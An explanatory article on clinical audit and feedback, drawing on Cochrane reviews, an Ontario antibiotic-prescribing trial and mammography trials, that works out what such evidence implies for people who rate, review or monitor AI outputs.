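# Clinical audit and feedback: lessons for people who check AI outputs

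## What audit and feedback is, and who checks AI outputs

Audit and feedback is a method of improving professional work. Someone measures how a professional or team has performed over a period, compares the result with a standard, and reports it to them. Hospitals, health-system payers and professional bodies have used it for decades, under names such as scorecards, dashboards, practice reports and benchmarking. Researchers have tested it unusually often. The current edition of *Audit and feedback*, a systematic review from Cochrane, an international network that pools medical trials, covers 292 randomized trials. The method improved practice by a small to moderate amount on average, but the effect varied widely between trials.

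Like the professionals in those trials, people who check AI outputs make many similar judgments and often hear nothing about the ones that went wrong. But the trials all took place in health care, and in 237 of them the recipients were physicians, so any lesson for AI work is an inference from medicine unless someone has tested it on people who check AI outputs.

Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, trace audit and feedback to Florence Nightingale, whose meticulous records from the Crimean War showed that mortality fell from 40% to 2% after she reorganized the soldiers' care. At the start of the twentieth century, the American surgeon Ernest Codman followed his patients after their operations and published his own mistakes under headings such as "Errors Due to Lack of Judgment". In 1956 the epidemiologist Paul Lembcke published an audit that was closer to the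 modern form. Surgeons in one hospital received data comparing their major pelvic operations, and the number of operations that assessors considered unjustified fell.

Several other practices resemble audit and feedback. Clinical decision support prompts a decision about one patient during the consultation, whereas audit and feedback shows clinicians their overall pattern of practice outside consultations. Audit also differs from research, which aims to discover the right thing to do rather than check whether people do it. Ivers and Foy also distinguish audit and feedback from the feedback given to students learning a skill, which has its own literature. A training exercise that gives a new AI rater the right answer after every item is closer to teaching than to audit, and the clinical trials of audit and feedback are a poor guide to it.

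### One cycle, with antibiotics

A full cycle of audit and feedback consists of a standard, a measurement, a report, a response and a second measurement. *Mailed Audit and Feedback for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Masucci, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Ontario, Canada, that had all five. Researchers had earlier judged about a quarter of the antibiotics prescribed by the province's primary care physicians to be unnecessary. The trial randomized 4,879 physicians, of whom 3,909 got a letter about their prescribing and 970 got none.

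The standard was other physicians' prescribing, plus a seven-day limit, beyond which a course of antibiotics counted as prolonged. The researchers measured prescribing with a provincial database that already linked prescriptions for patients aged 65 and over to the physicians who wrote them, so they didn't need to collect new data. The report was the letter. According to *Spillover From an Intervention on Antibiotic Prescribing for Family Physicians*, an analysis of the same trial, it went out from 15 January 2022 and contained the physician's own prescribing rate beside that of peers, the share of prescriptions that were prolonged, and teaching material on when to start an antibiotic and for how long. An identical letter followed about a month later.

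Each physician decided how to respond to the feedback. Some physicians want to prescribe fewer antibiotics but find the conversation with the patient difficult. Across two related trials, the Ontario team also tried mailing out a "viral prescription pad", which *Process evaluation of two large randomized controlled trials* describes as a communication tool to help physicians act on their intention to avoid antibiotics.

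The second measurement covered the first six months of 2022. Physicians who got the letter had a prescribing rate of 5.6%, compared with 5.9% for those who did not, a relative reduction of 5% (95% confidence interval 4% to 6%). That is about three fewer prescriptions per 1,000 patients, at a cost of C$5.50 per physician. In a standing program, the new rates would go into the next letter and the cycle would start again.

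The Ontario measure had a weakness that will recur in AI work. It counted every antibiotic prescription because the database had no information on which were appropriate, so a physician who withheld an antibiotic that a patient needed would have looked better. Masucci and colleagues therefore also looked at hospital admissions for severe bacterial infections, and found no sign of harm from undertreatment.

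### Why a report might change what people do

Feedback can help professionals because they mostly do not know how well they are doing. *Accuracy of physician self-assessment compared with observed measures of competence* (2006), a systematic review of 17 studies, compared physicians' self-ratings with outside measures. Of 20 comparisons, 13 showed little, no, or an inverse relationship, and 7 showed a positive one. In several of the studies, the least skilled physicians and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately.

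A later review by Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, is somewhat more favorable. It concludes that physicians' self-assessments predict their performance, but only weakly to moderately, and that the errors tend toward overconfidence. It separates calibration, which means knowing one's overall level (expecting to get 10% of first diagnoses wrong, and getting 10% wrong), from resolution, which means knowing which cases or topics one is weak on. A summary of past performance helps most directly with calibration. According to the review, physicians misjudge themselves partly because they seldom learn of their mistakes. A misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway, go to another clinic, or die. Someone who approves a faulty AI reply is plausibly in the same position, since the customer may never complain, or may complain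 to a different department.

People who learn of a gap in their performance still have to try to close it. The usual explanation for why they do is control theory, which comes from psychology and holds that people compare their present state with a goal and adjust their behavior to shrink the difference. *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions* (Ivers, Sales and colleagues, 2014) describes the recognition of poor performance as a cue for action in people who are motivated and able to act. It also describes an easier way to relieve the discomfort of falling short, which is to decide that the data are invalid or the goal is the wrong one. Much of the skill in designing feedback lies in making the data and the goal harder to dismiss.

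### Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory

Control theory covers only the moment when a person sees the gap. Brown, Gude and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)*, set out to cover everything from the choice of topic to the change in care. They synthesized 65 papers, mostly built on interviews and observation, about 73 feedback programs, and drew on 30 existing theories. In their account, successful feedback passes through these steps:

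1. Goal setting: someone chooses the standard of care.
2. Data collection and analysis: someone measures performance against it.
3. Feedback: the result goes to the health professional.
4. Interaction: the professional actually receives and opens it.
5. Perception: the professional understands it.
6. Acceptance: the professional believes it.
7. Intention: the professional plans to do something about it.
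8. Behavior: the professional does it.
9. Clinical performance improvement: patients get better care.

Many recipients add a verification step between perception and acceptance, checking the underlying records to see whether the report is right. One Californian physician received a report that listed 32 of 91 diabetic patients as having missing or poor test results. The physician went through the charts and found six mistakes on the first two pages.

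Each step depends on the one before it, so a failure at one step stops the rest. For example, clinicians can't accept a report they never opened. Some American primary care physicians in the synthesis thought their sample of patients was too small to represent their practice, so they ignored the feedback and any advice that came with it. In a Canadian program, physicians accepted that their care of chronic disease fell short and usually resolved to "try harder" at each visit. They did not set up reminders or a system for calling patients back, so the cycle weakened after they had formed the intention to improve.

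Improving a step that already works well does little to increase the number of physicians who act on feedback. In an invented example, 100 physicians get a report, 80 open it, 70 understand it, 35 believe it, 20 decide to change something and 10 make the change. If a clearer chart helped all 80 readers understand the report, and the later proportions stayed the same, the final count would rise from 10 to about 11. If resolving doubts about the data led all 70 who understood the report to believe it, the count would rise to 20.

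From 42 more specific hypotheses Brown and colleagues distil three propositions:

- Professionals and organizations have a finite capacity to deal with feedback. Programs do better when they demand less work, bring extra resources, or seem worth the trouble. Automatic data collection helps, as does sending the report out instead of leaving people to look it up.
- Professionals hold strong beliefs about how to care for patients, and they respond to feedback in the light of them. They tend to reject a report that they take to be a punishment, or one whose data they distrust.
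- Feedback works best when it directly supports what a clinician does for individual patients. Recent data help here, and so does a list of the patients behind the score.

Under the theory, feedback can also do harm. Brown and colleagues found gaming, where some professionals altered records or changed which patients counted to improve their figures, and tunnel vision, where some focused on the measured topic and neglected others.

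All 65 papers had methodological limitations, which Brown and colleagues rated as moderate in 47 of them. Interviews are a good way to learn why people ignored a report, but a much worse way to establish how many more would have acted on a different one. CP-FIT is therefore more useful for finding the step where a feedback program broke down than for predicting the size of its effect. Applying it to people who check AI outputs is an inference, though a fairly safe one for the early steps, because a reviewer of AI text, like a physician, has to open a report before it can do any good.

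### Raters, reviewers and monitors

An overseer is anyone who checks AI outputs, and the work comes in three main kinds.

A rater scores outputs, often so that a developer can use the scores in training. A typical job is to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A rater's mistakes cause harm indirectly. For example, a rater who habitually prefers long answers pushes the model toward long answers.

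A reviewer approves or corrects outputs before anyone uses them, as a software developer does when reading an AI agent's code before it goes into the product. A monitor watches a running system for rare failures, for example by following an agent's actions and halting it before it deletes a database.

One person may do several of these jobs in an afternoon. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, monitored it in real time and reviewed the finished code. They aimed for efficient oversight more than perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the study is better evidence of what this work involves than of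 how common each habit is.

The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) stresses that putting a person in any of these positions does not by itself prevent errors. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. For example, a reviewer might approve a fluent, confident reply without looking up the refund amount in it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, lists design and context among the causes of this bias. A report on a reviewer's past performance does not change either of them.

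Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

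### Forty reviewers and 10,000 replies

A hypothetical company uses AI to write replies to its customers. Each month 40 reviewers check 10,000 replies, 250 each, and either approve each reply or flag it for correction. The prevalence of serious errors (the share of replies that contain one) is 2%, so 200 replies a month are faulty, about five per reviewer. The reviewers flag 70% of the faulty replies and 10% of the sound ones.

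| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound replies | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,120 | 8,880 | 10,000 |

The overseer flags 70% of faulty outputs (the catch rate) and 10% of sound ones (the false-alarm rate). Sixty serious errors reach customers every month, and only one flag in eight points to a real error.

A single accuracy score would hide most of this. The reviewers judge 8,960 of 10,000 replies correctly, or 89.6%, while a reviewer who approved every reply without reading it would score 98%.

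Even the two rates leave a question open, because a person can catch more errors in two quite different ways. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions made on uncertain evidence, keeps them apart. It treats every reply as arousing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, more on average when the reply is faulty, though with a good deal of overlap. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells faulty replies from sound ones, or how far apart the two averages lie. The criterion is how much suspicion the reviewer demands before flagging. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of reply, the two rates are enough to calculate sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′, and the criterion, c. The function z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve:

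d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.524 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.81

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.524 − 1.282) ≈ 0.38

A criterion of zero would mean no leaning either way. At 0.38 the reviewers lean toward approving.

Now suppose the reviewers become more suspicious without becoming more skilled, and flag 20% of sound replies instead of 10%. With d′ still at 1.81, the catch rate rises to about 83%. About 33 errors a month escape, down from 60, but the number of sound replies held up doubles from 980 to 1,960. To reach 83% without extra false alarms, the reviewers would need a d′ of about 2.25, which means getting better at telling faulty replies from sound ones. If a feedback report contained only the catch rate, reviewers would get the same credit for either change, and flagging more is by far the easier of the two.

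The Ontario researchers' database already held every prescription they wanted to count, but the company has no record of which errors were missed. A second check of the 1,120 flagged replies would find the 140 real errors, but the 60 missed errors are unmarked among the 8,880 approved replies. The company cannot know that the catch rate is 70% until someone rechecks approved replies or plants known errors.

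## How much improvement to expect, and from whom

Audit and feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals did the desired thing by a mean of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), according to the current Cochrane review. If 70% of a clinic's patients got a recommended test without feedback, about 76% would get it with feedback. The median gain was 2.7 points, and the middle half of the results ranged from no change to a gain of 8.6 points. These figures come from the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback and recorded whether or not professionals did a particular thing. Effects on prescribing and test-ordering, the two most common targets, were similar.

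Cochrane published these figures in March 2025 and issued a new version of the review in 2026. The pooled effects are the same in both summaries, and the evidence in both versions stops at June 2020. Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2026) reprinted the 2025 summary in Spanish as *Efectos sobre la práctica profesional de las auditorías con retroalimentación*.

### Why the mean is more than twice the median

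Unlike the mean, the median doesn't depend on how large the largest gains were, because it is the middle result when all the results are sorted by size. If ten outcomes changed by −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 14 and 30 points, the median change is 2.5 points and the mean is 6. Half of that mean comes from the one outcome that improved by 30 points.

The Cochrane team also weighted the mean so that trials with more information counted for more. It allowed for dependence between outcomes from the same trial and between patients who share a doctor. Each doctor tends to treat similar patients in the same way, so a trial with 1,000 patients and 20 doctors contains much less information than 1,000 separate decisions would.

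A health system that runs dozens of feedback programs can reasonably plan with the mean, since a few large successes will offset many small results. A company starting one program should pay more attention to the median, because about half of the results in the review fell below 2.7 points.

The confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2 points describes the uncertainty about the average effect across trials. More trials would narrow it without making the next program's effect any more predictable. A prediction interval gives a range for the effect in a new setting. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues recommend it for showing how much effects vary between studies. The interquartile range of 0 to 8.6 points gives a rougher idea of this variation. A quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss, and a quarter showed a gain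 of at least 8.6 points. Some of that spread is due to chance, because a small trial's result can be well above or below the true effect.

At the hypothetical company with 40 reviewers, where 60 serious errors a month reach customers, a gain of 2.7 points would cut that number to about 55, 6.2 points to about 48, and 8.6 points to about 43. These figures illustrate the size of the clinical effects and are not estimates of what the company would achieve.

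It also leaves out false alarms. If the reviewers' catch rate went from 70% to 76.2% only because they became more suspicious, their false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to about 13.7%. Each month they would catch 12 more errors but delay about 365 more sound replies.

### Feedback rarely came alone

Most of the trials tested feedback combined with other interventions. Of the 678 study arms, 56% included clinician education and 15% included reminders. The Cochrane team counted 48 behavior change techniques, with an average of about five in each arm and as many as 29 in one. Effects were larger where there were more co-interventions. A company that sends its reviewers only a report, with no training or reminders, should therefore expect less than the average improvement.

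The team judged 39% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or conduct could have distorted the results, and rated its certainty in the pooled effects as moderate. The Ontario trial of prescribing letters took place in 2022, too late to be included in the 292 studies. The review lists trials found in an extra search in February 2022 only as awaiting classification.

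The clinical studies also mostly covered a different kind of work from checking AI outputs. Nearly half targeted prescribing, and about a third targeted test ordering. A physician who learns that they order too many scans generally knows how to order fewer, but a reviewer who learns that they miss 30% of serious errors may not know what those errors look like. The clinical average therefore probably overstates how much feedback would help reviewers catch errors, though this can't be confirmed from the trials in the review.

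### The estimates since 2003

Cochrane has pooled the evidence several times, and every edition has found a small to moderate benefit.

| Edition | Search ended | Trials in the estimate | Median gain in points (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | January 2001 | 47 | 7 (2 to 11) |
| 2006 | January 2004 | 49 | 5 (3 to 11) |
| 2012 | December 2010 | 62 | 4 (1 to 16) |
| 2025 and 2026 | June 2020 | 177 | 2.7 (0 to 8.6) |

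To find out what the later trials had added, Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, took 98 comparisons from 62 trials in the 2012 edition and recalculated the median gain as they added each one in order of publication. The median was 5.7 points after 51 comparisons from the 30 trials published by about 2003, 3.5 after 86 comparisons, and 4.4 after all 98. They concluded that the estimate had become stable by 2003. "Stable" is slightly too strong, since the median later moved by about two points, but the later trials would not have changed the mind of anyone who had read the first 30.

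Knowledge of what makes feedback work had hardly advanced either. Ivers and colleagues complained that researchers kept repeating work already done. In nearly half of the trials, the professionals received feedback only once. Ivers and colleagues suggested that further trials of feedback against usual care may no longer be ethical for common conditions in common settings, and that researchers should compare one way of giving feedback with another. They made an exception for professions and behaviors that past trials have neglected, where a few new trials could show whether the usual effect holds, and that exception covers people who check AI outputs.

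The falling medians in the table may not mean that feedback has become less effective, because the editions selected trials and outcomes differently. The 2014 analysis used each trial's primary outcome, or the median where there were several, and included only trials in which feedback was the core of the program. The current review includes trials with feedback in any arm and counts every practice that the feedback targeted. Secondary targets probably improve less than main ones, which would lower the median. Ivers and Foy report that the analyses for the current review indicate a slight rise in effects over the past decade, perhaps because of better design. The finding that the estimates had stopped changing therefore applies only to trials published up to 2010.

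### A check from antibiotic prescribing

An average pooled across diabetes tests, X-rays and prescriptions might not describe any of them well. A review of one domain is a useful check, and there are enough trials of feedback on antibiotic prescribing for one. *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (2025), by Xu, Brown and colleagues, pooled 56 randomized trials. Its search ran to May 2024, almost four years later than Cochrane's.

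| Outcome | Trials | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Total antibiotic prescribing | 21 | 11% (5% to 16%) |
| Starting an unnecessary antibiotic | 16 | 23% (13% to 32%) |
| Prolonged courses | 4 | 13% (6% to 19%) |
| Choosing a broad-spectrum antibiotic | 17 | 17% (7% to 25%) |

These are relative reductions, so their size in percentage points depends on the physicians' starting rate. If physicians gave antibiotics in 25% of the cases where they should have withheld them, a 23% relative reduction would lower that rate to about 19%. The gain of about six points is close to Cochrane's mean. If the rate started at 5%, the same relative reduction would be about one point.

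The effect on unnecessary prescriptions was about twice the effect on total prescribing. One plausible reason is that the total includes prescriptions that patients needed, which good feedback should not reduce.

Effects varied a great deal even within this one domain, so restricting the question to one behavior did little to make the next result predictable. For total prescribing, I², which estimates how much of the variation between trials' results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97%. The Ontario letters' 5% relative reduction was at the weak end of the range for the average effect.

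Xu and colleagues' review is only partly independent of Cochrane's, because Noah Ivers led both and both could include trials published before mid-2020. But Xu's review does show that the benefit persists when the search is extended by four years and the topic is narrowed.

### Feedback that lowers performance

Feedback on performance has been studied for longer outside medicine, with more mixed results. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got feedback did better than about 66% of those who did not. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse.

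Kluger and DeNisi's average effect of 0.41 is about twice the clinical one. Cochrane's odds ratio of 1.47 is equivalent to about 0.21 on the same scale, using the standard conversion (the natural logarithm of the odds ratio multiplied by √3/π). The comparison is loose because Kluger and DeNisi studied feedback in general, not audits of clinical practice.

Kluger and DeNisi found that neither sampling error nor the sign of the feedback (whether the news was good or bad) could explain the failures. In their own explanation, feedback intervention theory, feedback can direct a person's attention to the details of the task and how to do it, to the motivation to do it, or to matters beyond the task, including the self. They found that feedback became less effective as attention moved away from the task and closer to the self. The nature of the task also mattered, in ways they described as still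 poorly understood.

A report that shows a reviewer four replies in which they approved a wrong refund amount directs their attention to refund amounts. If the report only grades their month "below standard", they are more likely to think about their standing with the manager. Ivers and Foy similarly write that when medical professionals take feedback as a threat to their identity, it can worsen burnout or lead them to disengage from efforts to improve quality.

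About a quarter of the results in the Cochrane review were at zero or below, including outcomes that did not change. Ivers and colleagues noted in their 2014 agenda for the field that a quarter of the interventions in the earlier edition also had a null or negative effect. Clinical audit therefore seems to backfire less often than feedback in general, but still often enough that a company should not assume a report is harmless because it is cheap.

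### Who starts low

Baseline performance, or how well people did before they received feedback, is the most consistent clue to who will benefit. The Cochrane editions of 2003, 2006 and 2012 all concluded that the effects of feedback depend on it, and the current edition found larger effects where it was lower. In the 2014 cumulative analysis, the link was already statistically significant in the trials published up to 2002 (p = 0.021) and became stronger as later trials were added (p < 0.001 by 2010).

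Two trials that Ivers and Foy describe show how much the starting point can matter. In 25 hospitals serving rural areas of China, doctors were giving antibiotics to about four in five children with upper respiratory infections. Some of the hospitals introduced monthly peer review of prescribing, along with guidelines, training and advice for parents. Within six months, their prescribing rate fell from 82% to 40%, while the rate in the other hospitals fell from 75% to 70%. After adjustment for the different starting rates and other factors, the program reduced prescribing by 29 percentage points. In West Yorkshire, England, a program based on quarterly feedback reports reduced high-risk prescribing in general practices from 7.2% to 5.2%. Because the Yorkshire practices started at 7.2%, they could not have improved by 29 points. As a proportion of the starting rate, the two effects are much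 closer, at roughly a third in China and just over a quarter in Yorkshire.

#### The arithmetic of ceilings

A gain of 6.2 points cannot apply to everyone. It would take a reviewer with a catch rate of 95% to 101%. An odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of catching an error are the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it, so a catch rate of 70% gives odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Cochrane's pooled odds ratio of 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 1.64) means that feedback multiplied the odds of the desired practice by 1.47:

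new odds = 1.47 × 2.33 = 3.43

new catch rate = 3.43 / (1 + 3.43) = 77.4%

The same multiplication gives different gains at different starting points. The last column assumes 200 faulty replies.

| Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Gain in points | Missed errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.0% | 4.0 | 180 and 172 |
| 40% | 49.5% | 9.5 | 120 and 101 |
| 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 | 60 and 45 |
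| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 | 10 and 7 |

At 70%, applying the odds ratio leaves 45 missed errors, and applying the mean gain of 6.2 points leaves 48. The two averages summarize the same trials on different scales, and neither is a forecast for people who check AI outputs.

In this calculation, the gain is largest for someone who starts out catching about 45% of errors, and it is smaller for people who start higher or lower. Someone who catches only 10% gains little. This fits the advice of Ivers and Foy, who think feedback is unlikely to be useful where there is little room for improvement, and that a very large gap may call for something more intensive than feedback alone.

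A reviewer who already catches 95% of errors and improves by 1.5 points misses about 31% fewer errors, compared with 16% fewer for a reviewer who starts at 40% and gains more points. If each missed error is very harmful, feedback for the best reviewers may still be worth sending.

A team's average also doesn't show which reviewers have the most room to improve. Suppose half of the company's 40 reviewers catch 50% of errors and the other half catch 90%, so the team still averages 70%. With the same odds ratio, the weaker half would rise to 59.5% and the stronger half to 93%. Missed errors would fall from 60 to between 47 and 48, and about three-quarters of the reduction would come from the weaker half. The company therefore needs to know how much its reviewers' catch rates differ before deciding whom to give feedback to.

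#### Why comparing trials cannot prove it

The evidence on baseline performance comes mostly from comparisons between trials, which were not randomized to have low or high baselines. Clinics that perform badly differ from good ones in many other ways. For example, they may have an easy problem that nobody has yet tried to fix, or researchers may give them more help. The Cochrane team adjusted for the number of co-interventions, but could not adjust for every difference.

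A pattern between groups may not hold within them, either. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy, which Ivers and colleagues warn about in the 2014 analysis. Suppose that team A has an average catch rate of 50% and gains 10 points from feedback, while team B averages 80% and gains 3. Comparing the teams suggests that weaker reviewers benefit more. But team A could consist of reviewers at 40% who gained 5 points and reviewers at 60% who gained 15. In team B, those at 70% could have gained 1 point and those at 90% could have gained 5. The stronger reviewers in each team would then have benefited more, and a manager who sent feedback only to the weaker ones would have missed the larger gains.

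Chance can create the pattern too. Sharp and colleagues (1996), in *The relation between treatment benefit and underlying risk in meta-analysis*, examined a common method in medicine that uses the event rate in a trial's control group as its patients' baseline. They called the method flawed and its results seriously misleading. The method uses the control group's rate twice, as the baseline and in calculating the gain. Suppose several trials test a useless report, and everyone's true performance is 70%. In one trial, the control group scores 65% by bad luck and the feedback group scores 70%, so the trial seems to show a low baseline and a gain of 5 points. In another, the control group scores 75% by good luck and the feedback group again scores 70%, so the trial seems to show a high baseline and a loss of 5 points. Plotted together, such trials would make feedback appear to help those who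 start low, although it helped nobody. Sharp and colleagues found this form of regression to the mean worst when some of the trials are small or when true baselines differ little.

The size of this distortion in each feedback review depends on how the review measured its baseline. The 2014 analysis subtracted baseline differences from those after feedback. A feedback group that scored low by chance before its trial began could therefore look both poor at the start and much improved at the end. Statisticians have methods for correcting this kind of error and are still extending them, as Tran and Guolo (2025) do in *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis*.

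Another reason stronger professionals gain less is that they have less room to improve. In the table above, the odds ratio for feedback is the same for everyone, yet the gain falls from 9.5 points to 1.5 as the baseline rises. A review that measures gains in points can therefore find that baseline matters even if weaker professionals respond no more readily to feedback than stronger ones.

Sharp and colleagues preferred to look within each trial at characteristics measured before treatment. For AI oversight, that would mean measuring every reviewer's catch rate, assigning feedback at random, and then comparing weak reviewers who got feedback with equally weak reviewers who did not. Until someone does this, it is sensible to assume that low performers gain most, which agrees with the arithmetic and with every edition of the Cochrane review, but the size of the difference is unknown.

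The recipients' profession may also matter. In the 2014 analysis, the estimated effect was 23.7 points for non-physicians and 11.0 for physicians. These estimates come from a model that adjusts for many features, so they are useful for comparing groups but not as forecasts. Only 16 of the 98 comparisons involved non-physicians. Most people who check AI outputs are not physicians, but they are not nurses or pharmacists either, so the result is weak evidence that they would improve more than physicians.

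### A parallel among people who rate AI outputs

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the value of a different kind of help for raters changed as the raters improved. The researchers paid online raters to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Some raters had an AI assistant, built on the now outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro, that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its output. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident, where people judged more accurately than it did.

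In an early wave of the study, raters without help judged 67.3% of these sentences correctly, while raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations judged 73.3% correctly. The researchers later repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Accuracy without help had risen to 74.1%, and the search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The fullest version of the assistant, which included its reasoning, verdict and stated confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

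The ceiling cannot explain all of this. The early gain, from 67.3% to 73.3%, is an odds ratio of about 1.33, and the same ratio would still have added about five points for raters who started at 74.1%. But a rough calculation from the standard error puts the true early gain anywhere from about one to eleven points, so chance may partly explain why the benefit seemed to disappear. The evidence that the fullest version did harm is stronger (p = 0.004).

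The researchers also did not randomly assign skill. The raters had practiced on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and the mix of participants may have changed between waves. Skill is the most likely explanation for the difference, but others are possible.

Assistance also differs from feedback in that an assistant supplies information about the sentence on the screen, while a feedback report describes judgments the rater has already made. In the early wave, raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the assistant had got wrong, because they relied on it too much. A monthly report contains no verdict on the next sentence for a rater to copy, so it could not do harm in quite that way. The study gives a reason to check separately whether feedback helps weak and strong raters, but it can't be used to estimate the size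 of either effect.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the raters were not trying hard enough, by offering some of them a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Among raters without the assistant, accuracy on the same difficult sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If lack of effort was not these raters' main problem, a report that only urged them to try harder would have helped them little, however low their accuracy was at the start.

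Across all 1,918 sentences, unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last, a larger improvement than feedback produced on average in the clinical trials. A company that had started sending performance reports between those two waves could easily have credited the reports with the gain.

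## Deciding whether feedback is the right remedy

The clinical trials mostly targeted choices that physicians can change by deciding to, such as prescribing and test ordering. People who check AI outputs can't just decide to notice the next wrong refund amount, and this difference is the main obstacle to applying the clinical results to them.

### Following a rule and detecting a fault

To follow a rule, a person has to know it and be willing to apply it. To detect a fault, they also need sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. Reviewers can immediately change their criterion for flagging an output, but they can't improve their sensitivity just by deciding to.

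*How to Make Feedback More Effective?*, a study of reports for endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera), says that a procedural skill may be harder to change than prescribing or test ordering.

Even so, feedback seems to help endoscopists find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Assessment of the impact of power business intelligence on adenoma detection rate* lists feedback among the measures that have raised the share of patients in whom doctors find at least one adenoma. At one American hospital, the share rose from 44.7% to 53.9% with quarterly report cards, according to *The Effect of Midyear Report Cards on Colonoscopy Quality Measures*. The same article describes another group of endoscopists, who already met the national benchmark and did not improve with midyear report cards.

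One possible reason for the successes is that detection work includes steps that people can choose to do differently. An endoscopist can withdraw the camera more slowly, and a reviewer can open the customer's order before approving a refund. Telling a reviewer that they opened the order for only 60 of 100 refund replies would be close to a clinical audit, because the reviewer knows exactly how to reach 100. The clinical trials are a better guide to feedback on steps like this than to feedback on the catch rate.

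### Radiologists who read mammograms

Screening mammography is the nearest clinical equivalent to checking AI outputs. A radiologist looks at a long series of images, nearly all of them normal, and decides which women to recall for more tests. Two randomized trials have each tested a different kind of feedback for improving those decisions.

*Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation* (Geller, Bogart and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomized trial of 119 US radiologists who had each read a test set of 109 mammograms. One group got a DVD with 40 practice cases of types that radiologists had often missed or misread, including 18 cancers. For each case, the radiologist decided whether to recall the woman and marked the suspicious spot. The program then showed whether the answer was right, pointed out any important finding and gave the reason. A second group worked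 through the same cases in a one-day seminar led by two experts. The control group got neither. Most radiologists in the two training groups waited three to nine months before reading a new set of 110 mammograms, and 102 of the 119 radiologists finished the trial.

The DVD group improved more than the control group at marking lesions that three experts would have recalled (odds ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.81), without a significant change in false alarms. If the same ratio applied to the hypothetical company, the catch rate would rise from 70% to about 76%, and missed errors would fall from 60 a month to about 48. The researchers found no similar improvement in catching actual cancers, but the second test contained only 15.

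The seminar had a worse result. Its participants did not clearly catch more cancers than the control group, and their odds of leaving a normal case alone were about 20% lower. Spending a day discussing missed cancers may have made the radiologists more suspicious. The same drop at the company would raise the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 12% and delay about 215 more sound replies each month.

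All the radiologists, including those in the control group, received individual reports comparing their test results with those of the experts and their peers. The control group's catch rate rose by an average of 7%, compared with more than 10% in the other two groups. The trial therefore shows what practice cases add to an audit report, but not what the report itself achieved, because every group got one and had also practiced on the first test.

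*Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall* (Carney, Abraham and colleagues, 2012) tested an intervention closer to ordinary audit and feedback and measured its effect in real practice. Radiologists completed an online program of about an hour that showed their own recall and cancer detection rates beside their peers' rates and national benchmarks. It also showed how rare breast cancer was among their patients, discussed the fear of malpractice suits, and invited them to set goals.

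The program did not reduce recalls. After adjustment, the odds that a mammogram led to a recall rose 12% relative to the comparison group over the next nine months (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 1.00 to 1.27). Without adjustment, the recall rate fell slightly in the group that had completed the program and rose slightly in the other. Even radiologists who set realistic goals did not change. Only 31 of the 74 radiologists who had agreed to take part contributed to the main comparison, so the groups were no longer the ones that randomization had created.

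Carney and colleagues suggest that a single hour may have been too little. Another possible explanation is that the radiologists learned their recall rates without learning which recalls to drop. A radiologist who blindly applies a stricter criterion to lower their recall rate will miss cancers.

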